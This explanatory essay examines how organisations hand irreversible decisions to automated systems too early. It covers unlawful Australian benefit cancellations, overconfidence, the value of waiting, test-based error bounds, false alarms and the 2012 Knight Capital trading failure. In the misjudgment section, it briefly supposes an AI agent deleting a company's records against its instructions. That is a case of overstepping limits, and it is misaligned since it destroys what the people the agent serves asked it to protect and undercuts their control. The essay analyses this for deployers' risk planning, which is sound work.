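# Automating irreversible high-stakes decisions too early: how deployers misjudge their systems and which safeguards help

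## What it means to hand over an irreversible decision too early

Organisations use automated systems to sort applications, flag suspicious payments, place trades and pick out military targets. Some of these systems only advise, but others decide outcomes that nobody can fully undo, such as the loss of a month's income or a death. An organisation hands over an irreversible decision too early when it lets a system make that decision before it has good grounds to trust the system. People can then be harmed even when the system works exactly as its builders intended.

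Australia's benefits system provides a small example. Between April 2022 and July 2024, when job seekers kept missing compulsory tasks, officials had to judge whether each person had a reasonable excuse for the latest failure. If the official thought not, she recorded the failure on a computer, which immediately cancelled the person's benefit. A change in the law in April 2022 also required a judgment about whether cancellation was right in the person's circumstances. Although an official had looked at each case, nobody made that judgment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an investigation by the watchdog for federal agencies, found that the cancellations, which affected 964 people, were unlawful.

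The *deployer* is the organisation that puts an automated system to use and decides what it may do, whether it built the system or bought it. Here the deployers were the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which set the policy, and Services Australia, which paid the benefits.

### Who holds the decision

*Decision authority* is the power to make an outcome take effect. At the lowest level, the system makes a recommendation, as when software scores a loan application and a bank employee grants or refuses the loan.

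One level up, the system acts unless a person objects. Origin Energy, an Australian electricity and gas retailer, used such a system for customers in financial hardship, according to a case before the Federal Court of Australia. From 2019 to 2021, the system sent some of these customers a text message proposing higher instalments on their payment plans. If a customer did not call within three days, the system cancelled the old plan and set up the one with higher instalments, in breach of the law. A window for objections protects only people who read the message, understand it and can call in time, and it is risky to assume that customers behind on their bills will manage all three.

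At the highest level of automation, the system acts alone. *The Cult of AI*, a collection of AI failures from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes a largely automated process in Amazon's warehouses that tracked workers' productivity and could fire them without a supervisor's involvement.

These levels describe the rules on paper, but practice can shift from one level to the next without anyone changing the rules. For example, a reviewer who must clear 200 flagged files in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. If a proper check takes twenty minutes, she can properly check only 21 files and must accept the software's decision on the other 179. She is still allowed to overrule the software, but whoever set her quota has handed most of the decisions to it, quite possibly without noticing. A milder version of this shift happens when agreeing with the software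 takes one click and disagreeing requires a written justification.

Even when people have time to review a recommendation, *automation bias* can lead them to accept it. This is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite other available evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. Its example of omission is the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, when the system failed to tell a white trailer from a bright sky while the driver was watching a film.

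They also discuss the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. That system had no authority to prosecute anybody. It produced account balances, and people treated the balances as proof of theft despite substantial evidence to the contrary. (Whether "bias" is the right word for an institution that behaves like this is debatable. Kahn and colleagues themselves quote a researcher who blames a gross failure of management.)

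Giving reviewers fewer files helps if they lack time, but not if they have plenty of time and still defer to the system's output. Experiments on automation bias give some idea of what might help in the second case.

### What makes a decision irreversible

An *irreversible decision* is one whose harm cannot be fully undone, either because no amount of money would be enough or because it would take too long. A decision that causes a death is a clear example, because no appeal or payment can help the person who died.

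Many more decisions are reversible in law but not in effect. Suppose an agency wrongly claims that a tenant owes it money. The tenant pays the agency instead of the rent, and the landlord evicts him. A year later a tribunal cancels the debt and the agency refunds him in full, but another family now lives in the flat. The Australian cancellations had the same problem. Each one cost the person four weeks of income, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), and these people had little else to live on.

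Back payment replaces the lost income but not what the person lost by going without it. The government comes close to conceding this in its rules for claimants. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* invites claims for further losses, such as a late fee on a power bill, and suggests evidence such as rent statements and medical certificates. A heart attack or depression can count as an injury, but grief, anxiety or humiliation without such an injury does not, so some of the harm goes uncompensated.

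Then there are acts that people could reverse one at a time, but that a system repeats faster than anyone can correct them. A firm can trade its way out of one bad purchase, and an administrator can restore one deleted file. What defeats them is the number, which depends on three quantities:

wrong decisions = decisions per hour × share that are wrong × hours until the deployer finds out

The last of these is the *detection time*, which runs from the system's first wrong decision to when the deployer learns of the fault. A system that makes 1,000 decisions an hour and gets 2% of them wrong will make 480 wrong decisions if the fault goes unnoticed for a day. At 1,000 decisions a second, it will make about 1.7 million.

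Errors can also accumulate in a slower system if a fault goes undetected for long enough. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* describes a second fault in the Australian system. People whose payments were on hold had four weeks to get back in touch before they lost them, but the software counted from the wrong dates. The fault dated from December 2020, and staff came across it in September 2024 while changing the system for other reasons.

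Whether a decision is irreversible depends partly on how the deployer sets up the system around it. Deleting a database is irreversible only if there is no backup. Cancelling a benefit after two weeks' notice, rather than immediately, leaves time to catch a mistake. So a deployer who cannot yet tell how good a system is can sometimes make its errors easier to correct. But no safeguard can undo a missile strike once the missile has landed.

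### What overconfidence means

A deployer hands over a decision too early when the evidence available at the time cannot support giving the system that authority. The outcome alone does not show whether the handover was premature, because a well-tested system can still kill someone and an untested one can run for years without trouble.

The usual explanation for handing over an irreversible decision too early is *overconfidence*, which means believing that a system or one's own judgment is better, or that its quality is better known, than the evidence supports. Psychologists long used the word for several different errors. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), separated three of them, using the example of students taking a quiz.

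*Overestimation* is thinking that one performed better than one did, like a student who believes she got five answers right when she got three. A benefits agency overestimates its software if it believes that 95 of every 100 claimants the software flags are cheating, when only 70 are. The other 30 are false positives, honest people wrongly flagged as fraudsters, and the agency has planned for only five.

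*Overplacement* is the mistaken belief that one is better than others. For example, a trading firm reads that a competitor's software ran out of control and concludes that its own engineers are too careful to let that happen, though its procedures for releasing code are no better than the competitor's.

*Overprecision* is being too sure of an estimate, whether or not the estimate is too optimistic. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains the true answer (the length of the Nile, say), the range contains it less than half the time. A deployer might make the same error after testing a system on 200 cases, finding four mistakes, and recording an error rate of 2%. With a test that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%, or between 500 and 5,000 wrong decisions out of 100,000 a year. The range is even wider if live cases differ from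 the test cases. Even if 2% turns out to be correct, the deployer is wrong to plan only for 2,000 errors.

A person can make one of these errors without the others, and two of them tend to move in opposite directions. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks people overestimate their own scores yet believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they underestimate their scores yet believe they did better. Their explanation is that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they keep both estimates close to what they expected beforehand, especially the estimate for others.

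Suppose a student expected everyone to score about 5 out of 10 on a quiz, and is equally unsure about the difficulty of the quiz, her own relative ability and her gut feeling afterwards. The quiz is hard and she scores 2. In their model, she will on average guess 3 for herself and 4 for everybody else. Reasoning sensibly from poor information has led her to overestimate her score and place herself below the others. Overprecision is the most persistent of the three errors. Changing how researchers ask the question makes it larger or smaller but does not turn it into excessive doubt.

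The findings concern quiz-takers judging themselves, so applying them to a ministry judging its software requires further evidence. Any claim that a ministry is overconfident should still specify which error it made. A ministry that boasts of having the best fraud detection in Europe has shown, at most, overplacement, meaning that it overrates itself relative to others. The boast is not evidence that the ministry misjudged its own error rate.

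### Misjudgment or misalignment

Much of the worry about AI concerns *misalignment*, where a system pursues something other than what its builders intended. Deployer misjudgment is a different failure. To tell the two apart, it helps to ask whether the system did what its builders meant it to do, and whether the deployer had, or could have had, evidence that the system's behavior was not good enough for the decision.

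If the answer to both is yes, the deployer misjudged. Uber's self-driving car is a clear example. According to MITRE, its software recognised pedestrians only in or near a crosswalk. The software met its specification, but the company could easily have known that people also cross elsewhere. The cancellations that hit 964 Australian job seekers are another example. After the law changed, the software kept doing what its builders had designed it to do in 2018, even though advocacy groups had been warning the agencies about automation since the scheme began.

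The answer to the second question can also show that a deployer was not at fault. After one of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, pilots learned that the aircraft carried new software that could override their commands in rare situations, and that their manual did not mention it. An airline flying the plane, the deployer in this case, had little chance of discovering the problem. The fault lies with the builder, even though nobody would call the software misaligned.

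Some cases are mixed. The miscounted four weeks in Australia were an ordinary bug, so the system did not do what its builders intended. But DEWR had let that system stop people's income for almost four years, and checking a few cancelled files against a calendar would presumably have exposed the error. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on live systems by themselves, will produce many more mixed cases. If an agent deletes a company's records against its instructions, that looks like misalignment, but if the builder's published tests had already shown that the model sometimes ignores such instructions, the company could have known this before it gave the agent access. As builders learn and publish more about how their models misbehave, deployers should plan for more of this misbehaviour.

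This test needs a limit on what evidence a deployer "could have had", because otherwise every accident would count as a misjudgment. A sensible limit is the evidence the deployer would have found by checking the system in proportion to the stakes. An agency about to cut off someone's income should check its system more thoroughly than a shop that recommends shoes.

Deployers can misjudge a system without being overconfident in it. MITRE cites a 2012 finding by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, that the urgent needs of conflict drove most deployments of unmanned systems, which reached the field with too little support and training. A commander who knows a system is immature but deploys it because the alternative looks worse may be wrong without overrating the system. DEWR told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that it had thought the new law described what it already did. Its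 mistake seems to have been a failure to check more than excessive faith in the software.

### Where the evidence comes from

The evidence is uneven. Official inquiries and court cases draw on internal documents and sworn testimony, and they show in detail how a particular decision came about. Companies and regulators publish incident reports. Experiments measure how often people catch errors in a machine's advice, under well-controlled conditions but usually with little at stake. There are also mathematical models of when to delegate, and a smaller number of field trials. The inquiries are the most detailed of these sources and the easiest to misread, because the failures that lead to inquiries are not a random sample of automated decisions. Systems that work correctly don't prompt inquiries, and neither does harm that nobody has noticed. In Australia, the agencies' own quality checks did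 not pick up the unlawful cancellations.

Nobody can therefore work out from inquiries how often automation goes wrong, and it is hard to learn from them why it does. Suppose managers ignored warnings in all of twenty failed projects, but also in 180 of 200 successful ones. Ignored warnings would then only weakly distinguish the failures from the successes, and inquiries almost never report the figure for successes. Hindsight is another problem because, as Collins points out in *Overconfidence*, stories of overconfidence and downfall rarely rest on any measure of confidence taken beforehand. A test report or an email from before the launch is therefore better evidence than what a manager remembers believing once the damage is public.

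## Theory: when delegating an irreversible decision is worth the risk

Disputes over land first led economists to study the choice between acting irreversibly now and waiting to learn more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered projects with uncertain environmental costs. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both found that if better information may arrive later, a positive expected net benefit is not enough to justify an irreversible project. The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how sure a deployer should be before it delegates an irreversible decision.

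### The value of waiting

Suppose an agency is considering a system that will earn 10 in each of two periods if it works and cause a permanent loss of 60 if it does not. The agency can deploy now, or it can run a one-period pilot, which reveals whether the system works, and deploy in the second period only if it does.

If the system has an 80% chance of working, deploying now is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4 on average. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the agency earns nothing during the pilot but avoids any chance of the loss. So the agency should wait, even though deploying now has a positive expected value. An agency that checks only whether the expected value is positive will deploy whenever the chance of success is above 75%. Henry showed that this kind of reasoning leads to irreversible choices too often, even for someone who is not averse to risk.

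Waiting gives up one period's earnings (8 on average) and avoids the loss (12 on average). As the chance of success rises, the agency gives up more by waiting and avoids less, and the two are equal at 6/7, or about 86%. In general:

break-even belief = permanent loss ÷ (permanent loss + one period's earnings)

If the possible loss were 600 instead of 60, the agency would need to be more than 98% sure.

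Now take an agency that believes the chance is 95%. By its own reckoning, deploying now is worth 16 and waiting is worth 9.5, so it deploys. If the true chance is 80%, it has given up an option worth 8 for one worth 4, and it runs a one-in-five risk of a permanent loss that it took to be one in twenty. Its arithmetic is fine, and the whole mistake is in the 95%. (If 95% is correct, deploying now is right. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that irreversibility raises the bar for acting and doesn't forbid it.)

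The example assumes that the pilot costs nothing, harms nobody and is always accurate. It also assumes that the agency values earnings equally in both periods and bears the whole loss, though in practice others often bear part of it. If the agency bears only 20 of the 60 and claimants bear the rest, its private break-even belief falls to 67%, so at an 80% chance of success it will deploy even if it isn't overconfident. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a similar conclusion in a model of a whole economy, where firms adopt a risky technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

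The quality of the pilot matters just as much. If the agency learns nothing from the pilot, its belief is still 80% when the pilot ends. Deploying for the one remaining period is then worth 8 − 12 = −4, so the agency would drop the project. Waiting is therefore worth 0, and deploying now is better because it is worth 4. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates the value of learning while waiting from the value of being able to act later. In this example, at 80%, all the value of waiting comes from learning.

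Most pilots fall somewhere in between. If a pilot never fails a good system but catches only half of the bad ones, waiting is worth 2, which is less than deploying now. The pilot has to catch two thirds of the bad systems before it is worth the delay. A short pilot that almost any system would pass can therefore leave an agency worse off than no pilot, and may also make the agency overconfident.

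A pilot can also teach an organisation how to use a system, which is separate from learning whether the system is safe. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI, pilot it or wait for better models. Piloting beats waiting only if what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari also finds that rapid progress in AI can be a reason to postpone full deployment, since a firm that commits now may be unable to benefit fully from later models.

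Some faults show up only in real use. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of offshore oil, where a company has to drill to learn whether a site is worth developing. They accept that this strengthens the case for *some* early development, but the right amount depends on how quickly the information arrives. If the first thousand decisions would expose a fault, the agency has no reason to let the system make a million before checking. This is the theoretical case for staged release, which expands a system's authority in steps.

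### How harm accumulates

The loss of 60 was a fixed number, but real losses grow until somebody notices the fault. The earlier formula for wrong decisions needs one more term to count the permanent harms:

permanent harms = decisions per day × detection time in days × error rate × share of errors that cannot be undone

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day, 2% of them are wrong, and 40% of the errors cannot be repaired. If the deployer takes 90 days to find out, the system will have made 1,800 errors by then, and 720 of them will have done permanent harm.

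Halving any one of the four terms halves the harm, but some are much easier to halve than others. Reducing the error rate from 2% to 0.2% might take years of engineering. Suppose instead that an employee checks ten randomly chosen decisions every day, and the agency stops the system when she finds a wrong one. Finding one takes about five and a half days on average, by which time the system has caused about 44 permanent harms instead of 720. Because the break-even belief depends on the size of the loss, an agency with a check like this can reasonably deploy with less confidence than an agency without one.

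This works only if she can recognise a wrong decision. A payment to the wrong account is easy to spot, but a wrong judgment that a claimant was lying may look just like a right one, however many files she opens. The formula also assumes that the deployer acts on what it learns. If the agency hears about the fault but leaves the system running, the harm keeps growing.

### What a clean test proves

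Before launch, the deployer has to estimate the error rate from tests. Suppose a system gets through 1,000 test cases without an error. If its true error rate were 0.3%, the chance of this would be about 5% (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰), and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. Statisticians therefore call 0.3% the 95% upper bound on the error rate. For *n* independent trials without an error, the bound is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for judging reports of operations without complications, as long as there are more than 30 patients.

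If the system then makes 500,000 decisions, the clean test is compatible with as many as 1,500 errors. To bring that figure down to five, the deployer would need 300,000 clean tests in a row. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a 2026 paper on safety tests of AI models, proves that for sufficiently rare harms, no feasible number of clean tests counts as informative evidence of safety.

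The 1,500 is an upper bound and shouldn't serve as a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper bound out of caution can lead to worse decisions. For instance, a deployer might reject the system above, with its bound of 0.3%, in favour of staff who make errors 0.2% of the time, even though the system is probably better. The paper recommends combining the test result with everything else the deployer knows.

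Researchers have found ways to learn more from a limited number of tests. Developers test language models on hundreds or thousands of prompts, while the public sends them billions a day, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to bridge that gap. The researchers measured how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, rather than only whether it did, and extrapolated from the riskiest prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether to worry, but being off by a factor of ten could mean 1,500 errors instead of 150.

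The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the testers chose *n* beforehand. A developer who patches the system after each failure and starts counting again will eventually get 1,000 cases in a row without a failure by luck, even if the patches do nothing. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) address a version of this problem in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. Their method bounds the probability that the next case will produce a kind of failure testers haven't seen yet, and testers can check the bound after every case and stop once it is low enough.

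A change in conditions is harder to deal with. The 3/*n* bound holds only if live and test cases come from the same population. Suppose 1% of the 500,000 live cases are of a kind absent from the test, and the system gets all of these wrong. It will make 5,000 errors, more than three times the supposed maximum, and running more of the old test cases would not have helped. The law can change too. In the Australian benefits system, a million correct cancellations before April 2022 would not have shown whether later ones were lawful. Li and colleagues can adjust their bound for a difference between test and live cases, but only if the tester knows what it is. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies similar guarantees for AI agents, cautions that these guarantees rest on assumptions that audits do not test.

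Removing a human reviewer also changes the conditions an agent operates in. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) points out that if a person was catching the agent's bad actions, a clean record is partly evidence of how well that person caught them. We can't tell from that record how often the agent will fail without the reviewer.

### Rare fraud and false alarms

Even an accurately measured error rate can mislead a deployer when the system is looking for something rare. Suppose an agency screens 100,000 benefit claimants, of whom 1% are committing fraud, and its software flags 95% of the fraudsters and 5% of the honest claimants. It would flag 950 fraudsters and 4,950 honest people, so about 84% of those flagged would be honest.

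| | Claimants | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,000 | 950 |
| Honest | 99,000 | 4,950 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,900 |

About 84% of the people flagged are honest. The software classifies 95% of each group correctly, but the honest group is 99 times as large, so the 5% of honest people it wrongly flags outnumber the fraudsters it catches. The software would have to flag fewer than 1% of honest claimants for even half of its flags to be correct.

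A badly chosen pilot can hide this. Suppose the agency first tries the software on files that its investigators already find suspicious, 20% of which are fraudulent. About 83% of the people flagged in the pilot will be guilty. If the agency then runs the same software on everybody, with the same error rates, about 16% of those flagged will be guilty. An official who remembers the pilot will think a flag is strong evidence of fraud, when it is now closer to a reason for opening the file. If a flag prompts a phone call, 4,950 honest people will be annoyed, but if it stops their payments, some of them may lose their homes.

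### Why the chosen system tends to disappoint

Suppose a ministry tests ten competing products and buys the one with the highest score. All ten are 90% accurate, but chance moves each score up or down by about 2 percentage points (the standard deviation for a test of roughly 225 cases). The winner will score about 93% on average, even though nobody cheated and none of the tests was biased. The ministry will therefore expect 93% accuracy and see about 3,000 more errors in every 100,000 decisions than it planned for.

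James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their calculations and a short proof. With three equally good options, the winner's score exceeds its true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and with ten options by 1.54. The proof compares the winner with the truly best option. The winner has the highest score, so its score is at least as high as the best option's. The best option's score is correct on average, and its true value is at least as high as the winner's. So on average the winner's score can't be below its true value, and it is above it if chance affects which option wins.

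The curse weakens when some options are clearly better than others, because luck then matters less, but it weakens more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, they originally reported that the winner is overrated by 0.22 standard deviations, then corrected the figure to 0.54 in 2007.

Picking the top scorer is still sensible. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, argues that the fault lies only in the estimate that comes with the choice. But a deployer needs that estimate to decide whether to give the winner any authority at all, and a small overestimate can push the deployer past the break-even belief. Smith and Winkler recommend moving each score towards what one would have expected before the test. If products of this kind average 90%, and true differences between them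 are about as large as those due to luck in the test, a score of 94% should count as 92%. Ben-Haim asks where the deployer would get these prior figures, a fair question about a new technology. A simpler remedy is to test the winner again on fresh cases and ignore the first score.

The same thing can happen when no single organisation compares options. Suppose fifty agencies each test the same mediocre system, and only those with good results deploy it. Most of the agencies that deploy will have had lucky test results. They will look overconfident to outsiders, although each may have tested carefully and believed its own results.

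### Accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems

The analysis so far treats each error as a separate event. In *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, the sociologist Charles Perrow wrote about accidents in which several small failures combine. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains the two properties that he thought made such accidents inevitable. In a system with *interactive complexity*, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't immediately understand. In a *tightly coupled* system, a change in one part quickly affects others. When a system has both properties, a failure can spread before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, and he concluded that people shouldn't build such systems where an accident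 would be catastrophic.

Perrow was also sceptical of adding safeguards, since each one makes the system more complex. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Deployers can use the theory to identify a risk that they would miss by testing each component separately. The theory also explains why speed itself is dangerous, as when software at the trading firm Knight Capital ran out of control in 2012. Slower systems can be tightly coupled too. Australia's immediate benefit cancellations left no time between an official's judgment and the harm, and a notice period would have loosened the coupling.

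Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy (backup parts and extra protective devices). Engineers can also simplify a system or separate its parts. They argue that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct a mistake. This objection seems right for benefits or lending, where a delay between decision and effect is usually acceptable. It has less force in high-speed trading or missile defence, where a slower system may be useless. Perrow's theory also gives no probabilities, so a deployer can use it to identify where trouble might arise but not to estimate how much to expect.

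### The cost of delay

Waiting has risks too, because people also make irreversible mistakes and go on making them while a deployer waits. Take the system that caused 720 permanent harms in 90 days. Suppose the caseworkers it replaced had been getting 5% of the same decisions wrong, with the same share beyond repair. They would have caused 1,800 permanent harms over those 90 days, 1,080 more than the software. An inquiry into the software would identify the 720 people it harmed but not the 1,080 it spared. If the deployer had waited 90 days instead, the 1,080 additional people harmed because of the delay would also go unidentified.

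So the right comparison is with the existing human process, not with a perfect one. The value-of-waiting example allows for this if "earnings" means improvement over the existing process. The worse that process is, the more is lost with each period of delay. If the improvement were worth 30 per period instead of 10, the break-even belief would fall from 86% to 67%. Delay can also leave a danger in place while people study it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of when AI developers should pause for safety research, counts the hazard that continues during the pause as a drawback of pausing. Some uncertainty also never goes away. Dulac and colleagues note that the Space Shuttle flew with more than 3,000 waivers for potential problems that engineers had not fully resolved. They add that requiring operators to resolve all uncertainty first would shut down most high-risk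 systems, along with services that society depends on.

Gans (2024) goes further in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, arguing that uncertainty can be a reason to adopt AI *faster* when harms show up only in real use. Suppose a system brings benefits of 10 per period and has a 40% chance of also doing damage of 30 per period. In the first period, the agency loses 2 on average (10 − 12), but it learns whether the system is harmful. If it is, the agency switches it off. If it isn't, the agency keeps using it and earns 10 in the second period, so that period is worth 6 on average (60% × 10). The total is 4, so the agency should adopt the system despite the expected loss in the first period. If the agency couldn't switch the system off, it would lose 2 on average in each period and shouldn't adopt it.

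Acemoglu and Lensman recommend gradual adoption largely because they assume that society learns about a technology's harms as time passes, however much it uses the technology. Neither this assumption nor the opposite one, that learning depends on use, is right for every system. An agency can discover that software misreads the law by testing it on old files, but it may have to use the software on real claimants to discover that frightened people stop applying.

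Gans's argument is weaker for irreversible decisions because by "reversible" he means that the agency can stop using the system. Stopping doesn't help the people the system has already harmed. In the example, the agency gets its information by accepting harm in the first period. The people harmed may not be the ones who benefit later, and comparing expected values can't determine whether that is fair.

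The comparison with people also has to include how the errors are distributed. Fifty caseworkers make different mistakes, so a claimant refused by one may be approved by another. One program makes the same mistake with everybody in the same position, so an average error rate of 2% could mean that it gets every case in a particular group wrong. But an agency can correct a program everywhere at once, which it can't do with fifty people.

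Finally, the human process is the right baseline only if people were making the decision before. Software often creates decisions that nobody used to make. If the agency in the fraud example had previously investigated only a few hundred tip-offs a year, most of its 4,950 honest suspects would have been left alone without the software. Where people already make the decision, the agency can record what the software would decide without acting on it, while staff make the actual decisions, and then have someone check a sample of both. This delays the benefits of a good system, but it gives the agency the two error rates that the argument from delay depends on.

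## Incident findings on fast-acting software: trading systems and AI agents

Knight Capital, an American firm that traded shares for itself and its customers, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs bought and sold shares by mistake for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. The order was part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, so no court has tested them.

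### How 212 orders became four million trades

The faulty program, SMARS, sent orders to the stock exchanges. If a customer wanted 10,000 shares, other software passed SMARS a single "parent" order, which SMARS filled by sending out smaller "child" orders. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded so far and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order could still trigger it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier step in SMARS without retesting Power Peg, so nobody noticed that the function would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was filled.

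In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch a programme for small investors' orders. To take part, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A "yes" would start the new function on a server with the new code but would start Power Peg on a server with the old code.

SMARS ran on eight servers. Knight installed the new code on a few at a time, beginning on 27 July, and a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The exchange's programme started only on 1 August, so the servers had presumably handled no live orders of the new kind before that morning, and installing the code in stages had given Knight no results to learn from.

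From about 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight employees as SMARS processed some early orders. The emails mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before trading began.

At 9:30 the seven updated servers worked correctly, but the eighth began sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but it did not pass this on to SMARS. By the time Knight stopped the orders, the old code had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 19,000 trades per order.

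Staff tried to find the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, perhaps because it was the most recent change. As a result, new orders began to trigger Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

Senior employees saw an unusually large position building up as soon as the market opened, so most of the damage probably came after they knew something was wrong, while people looked for the cause. If a firm insists on understanding a fault before it stops the system, its estimate of the harm has to include the time needed to find the cause as well as the time needed to detect the fault.

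### Which trades the exchange cancelled

The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. In those six, it cancelled only trades beyond a stated price. Shares in Wizzard Software, for example, had closed at $3.50 the day before and reached $14.76 during the incident. According to the notice carried by Mondo Visione, the exchange cancelled Wizzard trades at or above $4.68, about a third above the previous close. The exchange announced the stocks and prices but not how many trades it cancelled, so their share of the 4 million is unclear.

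Exchanges cancel trades under a rule on "clearly erroneous" transactions. Nasdaq's version, which Treasury & Risk (2012) quoted after a later mistake, covers prices "substantially inconsistent with the market price at the time of execution". Most of Knight's trades evidently didn't qualify. Buying General Electric shares at the going price is an ordinary trade, even if the buyer's software has mistakenly repeated it 10,000 times, and the seller has a fair claim to keep the money. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, defended this approach in a statement that CMS's *SEC* (2012) reproduced, arguing that clear rules gave the market certainty about which trades would stand.

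Knight therefore had to sell what it had bought. Popper (2012) reported a first estimate of $440 million in losses, or about $10 million a minute. Wagner (2012) reported that by October the figure was $461.1 million and Knight had taken a further charge of $143 million for the damage to its brand and competitive position. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones.

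### The controls that Knight lacked

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of accident in November 2010. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, requires brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange to have controls that act before an order reaches the market. Most of the rule took effect in 2011.

| What the rule required | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Controls that block orders once the firm passes a preset credit or capital limit | Position limits for some trading groups, but no firm-wide limit that could block orders |
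| Controls that block erroneous orders, including duplicates and orders of abnormal price or size | A price limit that did not apply to the 212 orders, and no comparison of orders leaving SMARS with orders entering it |
| A written description of the controls | A description that was still incomplete in the summer of 2012 |
| Regular reviews of whether the controls are effective | Reviews that never considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned |
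| A yearly certification by the chief executive that the controls comply | A certification that Knight had "processes" to comply |

The check in the second row would probably have saved the firm by itself. A program that compared shares ordered with shares traded would have found a mismatch almost immediately, whatever the cause.

The first row might have done so too. The unwanted shares went into an internal account, the 33 Account. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account's gross position, which is the value of shares the firm owns plus the value of shares it has sold without owning them, but nothing enforced the limit. Employees were supposed to watch a monitoring screen that sent no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

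By the end, Knight had unwanted purchases worth about $3.5 billion and unwanted sales worth about $3.15 billion, a gross position of $6.65 billion. Over 45 minutes, that averages about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in about 0.8 seconds, too fast for any employee to react, even one who was looking at the limit. The true time may have been longer, since only one server was faulty at first.

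Ordinary business might have tripped a $2 million limit, because the 33 Account held positions from several sources, and a firm that has to restart its systems every few days will be tempted to switch the limit off. But a $100 million limit would still have stopped SMARS after about 41 seconds. If losses grew in proportion to the position, Knight would have lost about $7 million instead of $460 million. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, so the technology was not the obstacle.

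The SEC also concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. That is true, but the check seems more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time. Before 1 August, a missed server was one of many possible faults, and checking the servers would not have caught a mistake in the new code itself. The order comparison and the position limit have the advantage of working even when nobody has predicted the fault.

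### What Knight's managers believed

Knight had a warning ten months earlier. In October 2011 it tested its disaster recovery over a weekend, using made-up market data. On Monday morning one trading desk's system was still using the test data to generate live price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

Knight responded by limiting that system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade and adding an item to a checklist. These repairs were sensible, but none could have helped with SMARS. The SEC criticised Knight for not considering whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

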